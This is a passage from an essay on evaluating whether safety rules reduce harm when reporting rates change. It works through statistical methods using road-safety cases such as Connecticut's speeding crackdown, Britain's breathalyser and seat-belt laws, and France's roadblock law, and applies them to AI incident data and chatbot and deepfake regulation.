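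OpenAI's new procedure may also affect which incidents become public first. The company aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer. The most recent months of the record may therefore include too few of these complex cases, which matter most to outsiders.

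### Counting under both definitions

When a definition changes, a regulator can ask for counts under both the old and new versions during an overlap period. If 300 incidents meet the new definition in that period and 240 of them meet the old one, an analyst can multiply later totals by 0.8 to continue the old series.

A researcher can also do this after the fact if the older records cover more incidents and are detailed enough. For self-driving crashes, that would mean applying the $1,000 threshold to reports from before June 2025, if they describe the damage well. Researchers can't apply the older, broader rule to later reports, because companies no longer report the crashes that the amendment excluded. IIHS has asked NHTSA to mark which part of the order each report falls under, so that researchers can separate the more serious crashes from the rest.

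Multiplying by 0.8 works only while the share of incidents that meets the old definition stays the same. That share may change as new kinds of incident appear, so the regulator should repeat the double count periodically. Even a perfect conversion cannot correct for companies becoming more or less willing to report.

### Severe cases and the mix of cases

Some outcomes, such as road deaths, are serious enough to be recorded whatever the rule requires. OECD/ITF's *Reporting on Serious Road Traffic Casualties* explains that many countries have good data on road deaths and define them the same way, as deaths within 30 days of the crash, but that their injury figures are much harder to compare.

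The chatbot market, where use doubled and harmful events rose from 1,000 to 1,400, can show how this helps. Suppose 5% of the harmful events were severe in both years and every severe event was recorded.

| | Year before the rule | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Severe events, all recorded | 50 | 70 |
| Minor events recorded | 150 | 350 |
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 420 |
| Severe share of the record | 25% | 17% |

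Severe events rose by 40% while use doubled, so severe harm per unit of use fell by 30%. The analyst gets the right answer without knowing what share of minor events was reported.

A reporting duty mostly adds minor incidents, since companies were already more likely to report severe ones. A fall in the share of reports that are severe therefore suggests that reporting has improved. But the share would also fall if a rule prevented severe harm without reducing minor harm, so an analyst has to check the number of severe cases too. Both checks require severity to be classified the same way over time. In Britain, the new recording systems classified as serious some injuries that would earlier have been recorded as slight, which raised the severe share for a reason unrelated to road safety.

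Using severe events to estimate the change in all harm assumes that the rule reduces severe and minor harm in the same proportion. For AI, even the count of deaths can depend on reporting, because officials record almost every death but may not record whether a chatbot contributed to it. If a new law prompts coroners to read chat histories, deaths attributed to AI will rise even if AI causes no more of them. An evaluator could instead count all suicides among teenagers, which doesn't require anyone to identify a chatbot's role. But AI may account for so few of these suicides that a real improvement would be too small to detect amid changes from other causes.

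### Matching two lists

Capture–recapture estimates how many events a record has missed. Biologists developed it to count animals, by marking the ones they caught and checking how many marked animals turned up in a second catch. An evaluator can use two independent lists of incidents in the same way:

N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

Here n₁ is the number of incidents on the first list, n₂ the number on the second, m the number on both and N the estimated total. If the lists are independent, the first list should contain the same share of the second list's incidents as it does of all incidents, so m ÷ n₂ = n₁ ÷ N. Rearranging gives N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

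In the chatbot market, suppose that the first list contains companies' reports to a regulator and the second contains cases that hospitals identified separately.

| | Year before the rule | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| On the regulator's list (n₁) | 200 | 420 |
| On the hospitals' list (n₂) | 150 | 210 |
| On both (m) | 30 | 63 |
| Estimated harmful events (N) | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Regulator's reporting rate (m ÷ n₂) | 20% | 30% |

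The estimates show that reporting improved by half, and dividing the estimated events by use gives the correct 30% fall in the harm rate. But the estimates are not very precise because the overlaps are so small. The usual 95% interval for the first year's total runs from about 700 to 1,260, and the estimated fall in the harm rate could be anything from almost nothing to about half.

Traffic researchers can use hospital records as a second list. From 1993 to 1995, a project described by the British transport laboratory TRL collected information on all road casualties who attended the emergency departments of a sample of hospitals, to cover accidents the police had not recorded. The police and hospital lists are not fully independent, because a bad crash tends to bring both the police and an ambulance. Making a separate estimate for each level of severity reduces the problem.

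The estimate is much less reliable when both lists draw on the same news. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on press coverage, so both miss any incident that no journalist reports. Suppose that 1,000 harmful events occur and 250 reach the newspapers. One database picks up 150 of those, the other picks up 125, and 75 are in both. The formula gives 150 × 125 ÷ 75 = 250, which is the number of events in the news but only a quarter of the true total. If a new law then increased press interest and 500 of the next 1,000 events reached the newspapers, the estimate would double with no change in harm.

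Appearing on one list can also make an incident less likely to appear on another. People who have complained to a regulator may see no point in complaining to a charity as well, which makes the overlap too small and the estimated total too large. A third list lets an analyst test whether pairs of lists are related, but it can't reveal the kinds of incident that all three miss.

The method also requires someone to recognise the same incident on both lists. If the analyst in the example found only 20 of the 30 true matches, the estimate for the first year would be 1,500 instead of 1,000. Outside researchers could not match any incidents using California's anonymised summaries.

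### Reports that arrive late

An evaluation soon after a rule takes effect will miss incidents that nobody has reported yet. The average reporting delay was 170 days for the autonomous-vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues took from the AI Incident Database. Delays that long will nearly always make the latest months look safer than earlier ones.

Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays with a method called nowcasting. In the simplest version, an analyst divides the number of incidents recorded so far by the share usually recorded by this point. If 40 incidents from the latest quarter have been recorded, and only 25% are usually recorded this soon, the estimate is 40 ÷ 0.25 = 160. Without the correction, incidents would seem to have fallen by 75% even if the true number had stayed the same.

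The correction assumes that delays have stayed the same, but a rule with a reporting deadline is meant to shorten them. If 80% of the 160 incidents were now reported in time, the record would contain 128, and the old correction would wrongly raise this to 512. The analyst needs to estimate delays again using incidents that happened after the rule, which means waiting until most of the late reports are in. Abraham and colleagues also distinguish the date of an incident from the date of its report, and any such correction requires both dates.

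### Best and worst cases

Often an evaluator will have no second list of incidents and no severe outcome that is reliably recorded. The evaluator can still work out the range of effects consistent with the record by calculating the change in the harm rate under the highest and lowest plausible reporting rates.

In the chatbot market, recorded incidents rose by a factor of 2.1 while use doubled. Suppose experts estimate that 15 to 25% of incidents were reported before the rule and 25 to 40% after it. In the worst case for the rule, the reporting rate stayed at 25% and the harm rate rose by 5%. In the best case, the reporting rate rose from 15% to 40% and the harm rate fell by 61%.

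That range is too wide to show how well the rule worked. But since 2.1 ÷ 2 = 1.05, the harm rate fell if the reporting rate grew by more than 5%. A new duty to report would very plausibly have raised reporting by more than that, so an evaluator could be fairly confident that the harm rate fell but unsure by how much.

The bounds are only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate them. If the true reporting rate before the rule was 5%, the bounds calculated above would not contain the real answer. Experts who know the incident count may also adjust their estimates towards the result they expect, so an evaluator should collect the ranges before anyone sees the figures for the year after the rule.

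## Before-and-after comparisons in a single place

After estimating how the harm rate changed, an evaluator has to find out whether the rule caused the change. The easiest approach is to compare the place that adopted the rule with its own past, because this needs no data from anywhere else. Governments usually judge their own measures this way, and Connecticut's governor did so several times in one year.

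### The Connecticut speeding crackdown

As governor, Ribicoff appointed the local judges who recommended licence suspensions, so he did not need a new law. He threatened not to reappoint any judge who seemed lax. Drivers lost their licences for sixty days after a second speeding conviction and indefinitely after a third.

In the first three months of 1956, Connecticut had ten fewer road deaths than in the same months of 1955, and Ribicoff spoke of "positive proof" that people were driving better. By the end of June, deaths were down 15%. The summer was worse, and by the start of September the year's toll was 194, compared with 195 a year earlier. Officials then defended the programme on other grounds, such as the rise in deaths nationally. After a better autumn, deaths for the full year were down 12%, and Ribicoff called the programme "definitely worthwhile".

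Campbell and Ross plotted deaths from 1951 to 1959, which made the 1956 figure look much less impressive. Deaths had risen more than twice as much in 1955 as they fell in 1956, and the falls in 1952, 1954 and 1958 were almost as large as the one Ribicoff celebrated. The exceptional toll in 1955 had probably triggered the crackdown. The longer series did favour Ribicoff in one way, because deaths had gone up and down before 1956 but did not rise in any year from then until 1959.

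Campbell and Ross also compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, using deaths per 100,000 residents. Before the crackdown, Connecticut's rate had either moved in parallel with the combined rate of the other four or risen relative to it, and in 1955 it was higher. Afterwards it fell faster than theirs, and the gap widened every year through 1959. Regression to the mean could explain why Connecticut improved in 1956, but it doesn't plausibly explain why the gap kept widening for three more years.

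The evidence is less clear when the states are compared individually. Deaths fell in all five in 1956, and they fell more in Rhode Island, which had no crackdown, than in Connecticut. An evaluator who looked only at that year would have found strong evidence against the policy. Over the next three years, though, Rhode Island's rate rose steadily while Connecticut's kept falling.

The crackdown was also milder in practice than on paper. Courts acquitted a larger share of drivers accused of speeding, and some people who lost their licences drove anyway. Suspensions for driving with a suspended licence rose from almost none to between 4 and 6% of all suspensions.

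### Measuring a break in a trend

Campbell and Ross called their design an interrupted time series. Researchers now usually fit an equation like this one:

Y_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D_t + β₃(t − T)D_t + e_t

Y_t is the harm rate in month t, and T is the month in which the rule starts. D_t is 0 before month T and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the trend before the rule, so extending β₀ + β₁t past T gives the counterfactual. β₂ measures any sudden change in level when the rule starts, β₃ measures any change in trend, and e_t is the part of month t's harm rate that the equation doesn't explain. The estimated effect in month t is β₂ + β₃(t − T).

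Suppose the harm rate in a chatbot market starts at 10 events per million conversations and falls by 0.1 a month, and a rule starts in month 24. If the trend continued, the rate would be 6.4 by month 36. If the fitted line instead reaches 5.0, the rule's estimated effect after a year is −1.4, which might consist of an immediate drop of 0.8 and a further 0.05 each month. Simply comparing the average for the year before the rule with the average for the year after would show a reduction of 1.2 even if the rule had no effect, because the rate was already falling.

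The equation assumes that the old trend would have continued in a straight line. That may be reasonable for a year or two of road deaths, but it is much less reasonable for AI, where a two-year trend can cover several generations of models.

Another problem is that ordinary significance tests treat each month as independent evidence. Neighbouring months tend to share causes, such as a hard winter or, for AI, a popular new product, so several high months in a row may reflect one event. Campbell and Ross warned that counting such months separately makes the usual tests of level and slope find too many significant changes.

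If each month's unexplained part has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous month's, and the correlation halves with each further month, then 60 months provide about as much information about the average as 60 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 20 independent months. A test that treats all 60 months as independent therefore understates the uncertainty by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and will raise a false alarm about 26% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

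In *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, the statistician Gene Glass reanalysed the crackdown with a method that allows for this. He used deaths per 100 million miles for 60 months before the crackdown and 48 months after it. He first removed the seasonal pattern, which mattered because deaths per mile usually dropped between December and January, when the crackdown began. His model assumes that a fixed share of each month's random shock carries over into later months. The result for Connecticut alone depended on that share, which he had to estimate. Across its likely values, the evidence for a drop ranged from negligible to just about significant.

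Glass got a clearer result by comparing Connecticut with its neighbours. With the best-fitting values, Connecticut's rate fell by 0.152 deaths per 100 million miles, while the average rate in the other four states rose by 0.256, a difference of 0.408. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in Connecticut's favour 6.5% of the time. Other reasonable values gave 4.5% and 3.0%. These percentages come from one-sided tests, which don't account for the possibility that the crackdown made things worse. Two-sided tests would double them.

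More than 60% of that 0.408 came from rises in the neighbouring states. The largest rise was in Massachusetts, which had made no comparable change. Under the best-fitting model, chance would produce a rise that large less than once in a hundred times. If the method can show a significant effect where there was no policy, a borderline effect in Connecticut is weak evidence. Glass also didn't correct for regression to the mean, and he wrote that he didn't know how to.

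Campbell and Ross concluded that the fall in deaths was sustained but that there was "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had caused it. That seems right. The widening gap is the best evidence that the crackdown reduced deaths, and it took four years to appear.

### Speed cameras and the worst sites

The same argument came up over British speed cameras. The authorities chose sites largely for their bad recent collision records, so collisions there were likely to fall even without cameras. The official 2005 evaluation of the camera programme reported 42% fewer deaths and serious injuries at camera sites, without correcting for regression to the mean. Opponents of cameras argued that much of the fall would have happened anyway.

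If 1,000 equally dangerous stretches of road each average four serious collisions every three years, about 51 of them will have eight or more in a given three-year period by chance. Those 51 will average 8.7. If the authorities put cameras there and the cameras do nothing, the average will still fall back to about four in the next period, and the sites will appear to have become 54% safer.

Real roads differ in how dangerous they are, so a bad record is partly bad luck and partly a sign of a bad road. Researchers can estimate the mix with a method called empirical Bayes:

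expected collisions = w × μ + (1 − w) × x

Here x is the number of collisions at the site and μ is the average for similar roads. The weight w equals μ ÷ (μ + V), where V is the variance in true danger among those roads. The estimate stays close to the average when the roads hardly differ, because V is small, and the site's own record counts for more as they differ more.

With μ = 4 and V = 4, the weight is 0.5, so the expected count for a site that had ten collisions is seven in the next period without a camera. If the site has five with a camera, the plain comparison shows a 50% fall, but the corrected estimate is 29%.

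The correction depends on which roads the researcher counts as similar, and that choice is open to dispute. A researcher who compares a busy urban junction with quiet streets will set μ too low and underestimate the camera's effect. Researchers can instead leave out the years that the authorities used to pick the site and compare the record after installation with the years before that period. This removes most of the selection effect, but it requires a longer record and a correction for the trend in between.

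Both remedies are hard to apply to AI rules, because there is rarely a long earlier record or a set of similar markets to show what an ordinary year looks like. The camera problem will recur whenever a regulator focuses on the companies with the most incidents, since some of them will just have had an unlucky year.

### Britain's breathalyser law

Researchers studying drink-driving laws improved on the Connecticut design by asking when and where a successful law should reduce crashes. Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967 made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. According to the Ministry of Transport's *First twelve months of "Breath Tests"* (1968), 1,152 fewer people died on the roads in the Act's first year than in the year before, a fall of one in seven. That comparison has the same weaknesses as Ribicoff's.

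Ross, who had studied Connecticut with Campbell, looked at the hours when drinking drivers are on the road. The Press's *Fewer Road Deaths* (1968) reported official figures showing that casualties fell by a third between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., compared with 10% overall. Better weather or safer cars would also have reduced casualties during the morning commute, so any explanation has to account for the much larger fall at night.

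The time of day at which casualties fell doesn't rule out every explanation other than the Act. Bennett and Westwick's *Report on a study of Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967* mentions the view that a government advertising campaign just before the Act caused part of the fall. If the advertisements discouraged people from driving after drinking, they would have reduced casualties in the same hours as the Act.

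Using the hour of a crash also avoids some of the reporting problems that new laws create, because a change in breath-testing procedures doesn't affect when a crash happened. Broughton's *Trends in drink/driving revealed by recent road accident data* studied casualties between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. because changes in the procedures for identifying drivers over the limit had made direct counts hard to compare over time.

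The Department for Transport's *Life-saving drink drive law turns 50* (2017) credits the Act's drink-drive limit with saving thousands of lives and cites a fall in annual drink-driving deaths from 1,640 to 200. But those figures begin in 1979, twelve years after the limit came in, so they cannot show what effect it had. Ross's research suggested that the Act's effect was temporary.

### France's roadblock law

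A French law that took effect on 12 July 1978 allowed the police to breath-test every driver at a roadblock, even without any sign of drinking. A government road-safety newsletter soon credited the law with 175 fewer deaths in July than a year earlier, although it had been in force for only part of the month and the first roadblocks were planned for August.

Ross, McCleary and Epperlein (1981), in *Deterrence of Drinking and Driving in France*, expected a sudden effect that faded, as in Britain. In their model, the effect k months after the first month is

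effect = ω × dᵏ

where ω is the initial change and d is the share of the effect that survives from one month to the next. Adding up all the months gives a total of ω ÷ (1 − d). For road deaths, ω was −155 and d about 0.78, which implies that the law prevented 694 deaths and that only about 5% of the effect remained after a year.

| Series | Initial change | Months until 95% of the effect had faded |
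|---|---|---|
| All road deaths | −14% | 12.9 |
| All road injuries | −12.5% | 8.4 |
| Deaths on Friday and Saturday nights | −35% | 8.2 |
| Injury crashes on Friday and Saturday nights | −35% | 9.6 |
| Deaths from Tuesday to Thursday | +32% | 3.4 |
| Injury crashes in the north | −16% | 30.4 |
| Injury crashes in the south | −8% | 4.8 |

Crashes fell most on weekend nights, when people drink most. These figures come from the gendarmerie, which mainly polices rural areas, so they may not hold for cities. Ross and colleagues used midweek deaths as a check and found that they rose. They describe the rise as statistically insignificant, but the t-statistic in their appendix is 3.47, which would normally count as clearly significant. If the rise was real, something else was affecting French roads that summer, but that would not explain why weekend nights became safer.

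The regional comparison is weaker than Ross and colleagues suggest. They found a significant fall in the north, where people drank more, and none in the south. But the southern estimate is so imprecise that the effect could have been the same in both regions. The northern estimate of 30 months is also an extrapolation, because the regional data ended in December 1978, less than six months after the law began.

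How fast the effect fades is also uncertain. Fading is a built-in assumption of the model, which estimates only the speed. For deaths, much slower fading would also fit the data.

Wholesale wine sales and traffic volumes did not change noticeably, so Ross and colleagues thought that people still drank and still drove but had stopped doing both on the same occasion. A roadside survey gave this some support, with the share of drivers over the limit falling from 3.4% in 1977 to 1.8% in the spring of 1979. But the survey found no improvement on weekend nights, when the crash figures had improved most, and it took place when most of the law's effect on crashes should already have worn off.

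Ross and colleagues thought the effect faded because drivers learned that they were unlikely to be punished. By the end of January 1979, the police had carried out 335,449 roadblock tests and recorded only 1,416 positives, or 0.42%. Many areas went months without a roadblock. One of the researchers watched gendarmes test 450 drivers in a night and record no positives, although he thought several results were plainly positive. The courts were also lenient. In 1979 they suspended 30,000 licences of drivers well over the limit and cancelled 217.

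A similar pattern is quite possible for AI rules. Companies may take great care in the first months after a law passes, when nobody knows how strictly the regulator will enforce it, and relax if no penalties follow. Evaluations at six months and at three years could then both be correct, even if the first found a large effect and the second found none.

### Tests of AI policy events

Abraham and colleagues, who compared the AI Incident Database with California's collision reports, also used the database to test whether events had changed the level of harm. They chose 17 events related to self-driving cars, including fatal crashes, regulatory actions and company decisions. For each, they compared average monthly incidents in the six months before and the six months after, and expressed the difference in standard deviations (σ) of the monthly series.

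None of the 17 changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The changes went in the expected direction little more often than chance would predict. Of the eight events expected to reduce risk, three preceded a fall, four a rise and one no clear change. Federal guidance in September 2016 preceded a fall of 1.17σ, and its successor a year later preceded a rise of 1.97σ.

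Abraham and colleagues think companies react so fast to a crash that six months of data capture both the shock and the response. That may be true, but the database averaged only 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, or three to four in each six-month window. With so few incidents, even a very effective policy could easily go undetected.

For deepfakes, they tested 22 events using an adjusted risk score. A model predicted the number of incidents each month from the popularity of deepfake software, Google searches and a time trend, and the score measured how far the actual number lay above or below the prediction. They compared three months on each side of an event. These are some of the results:

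| Event | Date | Change in score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas election deepfake law | September 2019 | −0.54σ | 0.305 |
| Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge | December 2019 | +1.77σ | 0.006 |
| California deepfake laws | January 2020 | +1.09σ | 0.146 |
| TikTok policy update | August 2020 | −1.78σ | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | +0.44σ | 0.288 |
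| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29σ | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues concluded that TikTok's policy had reduced the risk because a platform can control what its users post, whereas international agreements and broad laws cannot reach anonymous users. The idea is plausible, but the test barely supports it.

The database recorded about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in that period, so a three-month window would typically contain one. The score also uses the logarithm of the monthly count, which is undefined when the count is zero. The size of the fall therefore depends partly on the number used for months with no incidents.

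The fall also looks like the end of a temporary rise. The score averaged −1.42σ in the three months before Facebook's challenge and +0.35σ in the three months after it. It was still +0.05σ just before TikTok's update, then dropped to −1.73σ, close to its level the previous autumn. A separate analysis in the same paper dates the start of the low period to July 2020, a month before TikTok's update, and labels it "COVID-era suppression".

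Facebook's own ban on deepfakes, in January 2020, also makes it harder to argue that platform policies work. Abraham and colleagues included it in a "wave" of early bans and state laws, and the score rose by 1.00σ in the six months after that wave. The score rose by 1.12σ after a second wave, dated January 2022, which combined a technical standard with the proposal for the EU AI Act. Both rises were statistically significant. Changes after the third and fourth waves, in October 2023 and March 2024, were small and not statistically significant.

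Abraham and colleagues don't claim that bans and standards caused the two rises in deepfakes, which would be a strange effect. They think an existing upward trend explains both rises, and they describe the tests as showing only associations. But they credit TikTok's policy with a reduction based on the same kind of test, and the same caution should apply there.

The results for the EU AI Act are even less informative, and neither test can show whether the Act's duties reduce harm. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, none of its main duties applied yet, and even its first prohibitions took effect only in February 2025. The earlier test compares the six months before and after January 2022, but both periods came after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

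### What else happened in those months

New software could also explain any change in deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues found a lasting rise in the score from March 2022 and linked it to easier face-swapping tools, though elsewhere in the paper they attribute an explosion of deepfakes in 2023 to one of those tools. A rise beginning in March 2022 would fall within the six months after the second wave and make that wave look harmful. An evaluator could add a separate level change to the equation for each important release, but this works only if the release and the rule are far enough apart in time. If both arrive in the same month, the evaluator cannot separate their effects using data from one place.

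Policies also come too close together to test one at a time. On 30 October 2023, the US issued an executive order on AI and the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct, and the Bletchley Declaration followed two days later, so three-month averages around these dates use almost the same data. Similarly, in the self-driving results, a fatal Uber crash and Uber's suspension of testing have the same estimated effect, −0.68σ, because they happened in the same month.

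People may also respond to a rule before it starts. Ross and colleagues counted July 1978 as a month under the French law, even though the law took effect mid-month, because of heavy publicity in June. AI laws often give companies a year or more to prepare. If the harm rate drops from 10 to 8 when a legislature passes a bill and from 8 to 6 when the law takes effect, a comparison around the start date will find a 25% reduction instead of 40%. An evaluator can leave out the months between passage and start, or estimate a separate change for each date, but should choose the method before seeing the results.

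Other rules cover the market gradually, as the EU's duties for high-risk systems will, because systems already on the market are exempt. Setting D_t to 1 on the start date would treat the whole market as covered when most of it was not. It would be better to let D_t rise with the share of decisions that covered systems make, which requires someone to record which systems are covered.

Even with the right dates, an AI evaluation needs to compare a type of harm that the rule is expected to reduce with a similar type that it is not, as the French study did with weekend nights. If a rule requires extra protections when children use companion chatbots, harm should fall more among children than among adults who use the same products. A safer new model would probably help both groups, so a fall among children alone would be much harder to attribute to the model.

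## Comparing people the rule covers with people it does not

A comparison group can come from the same country, or even the same car. Britain's 1983 seat-belt law covered drivers and front-seat passengers but not people in the back. A mild winter or better ambulance care would help people in both rows, but belts directly help only those who wear them. If casualties fall in the front and not in the back, the law is a much more likely cause than the weather.

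The calculation is a form of difference-in-differences, which normally means subtracting the comparison group's change from the covered group's change. When the groups differ a lot in size, it is easier to compare proportional changes:

effect = (covered after ÷ covered before) ÷ (uncovered after ÷ uncovered before) − 1

If front-seat casualties fall from 1,000 to 760 while rear-seat casualties fall from 200 to 190, the estimated effect is 0.76 ÷ 0.95 − 1 = −0.20, a 20% reduction.

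This comparison relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule. It also requires that the rule not affect the uncovered group. Researchers argued for decades over whether seat-belt laws met this condition, because drivers who feel safer may drive less carefully and injure people the law does not protect.

### Britain's seat-belt law

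The UK seat belt law took effect on 31 January 1983 for a three-year trial. In the 1986 debate on whether to keep it, recorded in UK Parliament's *Seat belts*, a minister said that belt use in the front seats had never exceeded 40% before the law and immediately rose to around 95%.

The government asked two statisticians at the London School of Economics, James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, for an independent assessment. Harvey and Durbin (1986), in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, describe their method, a structural time series model. It splits a monthly series into parts, roughly as follows:

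y_t = μ_t + γ_t + βx_t + λw_t + e_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of casualties in month t, μ_t is the underlying level, γ_t is the seasonal pattern and e_t is noise. According to *The SSM Toolbox for Matlab* (2007), a software guide that reworks the example, the data ran from January 1969 to December 1984, and x_t can include the price of petrol and the distance people drove. The variable w_t is 0 before February 1983 and 1 from then on, so λ measures the effect of the law. A λ of −0.26 would mean that casualties were 23% lower than expected, since e^−0.26 ≈ 0.77.

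The model differs from a fitted straight line mainly in letting the level drift. Each month's level, μ, equals the previous month's plus a small random change, so the model doesn't assume that a trend from the 1970s would have continued unchanged into 1984. This makes the estimate of λ less certain, because part of any sudden fall might be drift.

An effective law should reduce casualties among the people it covers but not among others, and the results Blakemore quotes in *Trial Goes Full Circle* fit this pattern. The number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 23% among car drivers, about 30% among front-seat passengers and 20% among drivers of light vans, all of whom the law covered. Among people it did not cover, the changes were small and statistically insignificant: a 3% rise for rear-seat passengers, a 0.5% fall for pedestrians and a 5% rise for cyclists.

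The figures for deaths alone were harder to interpret. Deaths fell by 18% among drivers and 25% among front-seat passengers, but rose by 27% among rear-seat passengers. If something unrelated to the law had made the roads more dangerous, driver deaths would also have risen by 27% without the law, so its true effect on them was a larger reduction of 35% (0.82 ÷ 1.27 − 1). If belted drivers were taking more risks, the law caused some of the rear-seat deaths, and an evaluator should subtract those from the lives it saved.

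Durbin and Harvey doubted that driving had changed, because more dangerous driving should also have caused more serious injuries in the back seats, and there was no sign of that. They called the deaths an "unexplained mystery". Opponents of the law replied that the figures for deaths were more reliable than those for serious injuries. One MP cited an estimate that 59% of serious injuries to cyclists were never reported to the police.

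Nobody in the debate gave a reason why the reporting rate would have dropped around the time of the law, which weakens the objection that the records are incomplete. Deaths are also much rarer than serious injuries, so they vary more by chance. Some passengers may have moved to the back to avoid wearing a belt. That would fit with casualties falling more among front-seat passengers than among drivers, but it too should have raised serious injuries in the back.

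The best evidence for opponents of the seat belt law was the rise in cyclist deaths. Durbin and Harvey found that about 40% more cyclists died in collisions with cars. The MP Gary Waller told the Commons that there was no such increase in collisions with heavy goods vehicles, whose drivers did not have to wear belts. Comparing the two kinds of collision is a better test than comparing front and rear seats, because an increase in cycling would affect both.

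Shannon and Szatmari (1994), in *Seat-Belt Legislation and Risk Homeostasis*, later applied the same test to injuries. They compared collisions involving vehicles the law covered with collisions involving exempt vehicles, before and after the law. Most of an apparent effect disappeared once they adjusted for changes in how much people used each type of vehicle. What remained was a rise of 4% in cyclist injuries and 6% in pedestrian injuries from covered vehicles, relative to those from exempt vehicles (odds ratios of 1.04 and 1.06). They regarded this as minimal evidence, if any, of riskier driving.

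The geographer John Adams, the most prominent critic of the seat belt law, argued that it had merely shifted danger from people in cars to people outside them. In *Seat belt legislation and the Isles Report*, Adams writes that the Department of Transport had a statistician, J. E. Isles, check his work in 1981 using eight European countries with belt laws. Isles found no detectable change in their death rates, and the department did not publish the result. Waller added that pedestrian injuries had risen in all eight countries, which had a 1 in 256 probability of happening by chance.

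That figure treats the eight countries as independent coin tosses. They introduced their laws between 1973 and 1976, when an oil crisis was changing how much people drove across Europe, so a common cause could have moved all eight results in the same direction. Suppressing the report was bad practice, but the report is not strong evidence that belts endanger pedestrians.

### Three measures in one Act

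The Transport Act 1981, which introduced the seat-belt rule, also limited learner motorcyclists to motorcycles of up to 125 cc from 1 February 1983 and changed the drink-driving rules from 6 May. The minister claimed a net saving of at least 200 lives. Opponents argued that the drink-driving rules could explain the whole benefit. Deaths between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. fell by 23% in 1983, compared with 3% at other times, and 160 fewer drivers over the alcohol limit died than in 1982.

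Broughton separated the effects of the three measures by using a different comparison group for each. He first estimated the total fall in casualties early in 1983. He then estimated the effect of the drink-driving rules from how much more casualties fell at night than during the day, and the effect of the motorcycle rule from the fall in daytime casualties among motorcyclists. He attributed the rest of the total fall to seat belts.

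| Measure | Deaths prevented in the first year (90% interval) | Deaths and serious injuries prevented (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 491 (155 to 810) | 11,400 (8,830 to 13,800) |
| Drink-driving rules | 65 (−170 to 280) | 2,510 (1,560 to 3,390) |
| Motorcycle rule | 54 (−40 to 145) | 2,760 (1,600 to 3,780) |
| Seat belts | 372 (−45 to 755) | 6,120 (2,750 to 9,260) |

The drink-driving rules account for much less of the early-1983 drop in deaths than the opponents thought. Night-time casualties had been falling since about 1980, and once Broughton allowed for earlier trends, the drop in deaths was 12% at night and 8% during the day. But each subtraction adds uncertainty, and the interval for deaths prevented by belts includes zero. The evidence that belts prevented serious injuries is much stronger. The method also assumes that belts reduced casualties by the same percentage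 at night as during the day. Broughton supported this with evidence that belt use rose about equally at all hours.

These figures help explain why McCarthy, in *The benefit of seat belt legislation in the United Kingdom*, found little sign of the law's effect in the trend in deaths from 1976 to 1987. Saving 372 lives would have reduced all road deaths by about 7%, which is easy to miss in a total that was already falling.

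Broughton also re-examined pedestrian casualties. The Department of Transport's report had used a model with a straight-line trend and found that these casualties rose by 4 to 7% when the law came in. When Broughton replaced the line with a flexible curve, the rise in total pedestrian casualties disappeared. He concluded that researchers could now discount the idea that seat belts had led drivers to injure more pedestrians.

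His results for deaths don't quite support that. He estimated that daytime pedestrian deaths rose by 5%, or 82 people in the first year, with an interval from a 3% fall to a 15% rise. A 15% rise would mean about 250 more deaths, enough to offset most of the lives that belts saved. The data are compatible with no harm to pedestrians but don't rule out a fair amount of harm.

### The first American belt laws

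Eight American states introduced seat belt laws between December 1984 and October 1985. In *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States*, Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988) compared each state with a neighbour that had no belt law, such as New York with Pennsylvania. For a second comparison, they tracked deaths among rear-seat passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in the states with laws. They divided all death counts by miles driven.

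The main estimate uses the summed figures from the eight states, aligned by the month in which each law began. Front-seat deaths per mile fell by 8.7% relative to the neighbouring states. The rates for rear-seat passengers and people outside cars did not change. Any other explanation for the fall would therefore have to apply to these states but not their neighbours, and to front seats but not back seats.

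The results for individual states were much less consistent. New York had a significant fall both on its own figures and relative to its neighbours. Michigan and Texas had significant falls only on their own figures, and New Jersey and Nebraska only relative to their neighbours. Front-seat deaths in Missouri rose. Wagenaar and colleagues had 9 to 19 months of data after each law, and thought they could reliably detect a fall in a single state only if it was at least 6 to 10%.

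Other researchers used police crash records from nine states to forecast how many injuries would have occurred without the laws. Injuries were below the forecast in all 18 analyses of drivers the laws covered, and in 12 of these they fell significantly in the month the law began. Among people the laws did not cover, injuries were above the forecast as often as below it. The analyses overlap, averaging two per state, but such a consistent difference is hard to attribute to chance.

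### How much drivers offset the protection

The argument that drivers cancel out the benefits of safety devices is best known from a 1975 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman. He studied the first American car safety regulations, from 1966, which required seat belts and other devices. Driving fast saves time but increases the risk of injury. The argument is that a belt makes speed less dangerous for the driver, so drivers go faster. As Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) explain in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, a driver could take the benefit as safety, quicker journeys or a mixture, and theory alone can't predict which.

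Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without automobile safety regulations and found no overall benefit. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarizes his finding as more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists offsetting the lives saved in cars. Peltzman himself told the Chicago Booth Review (2016) that accidents had become more frequent but less harmful, leaving driver deaths unchanged.

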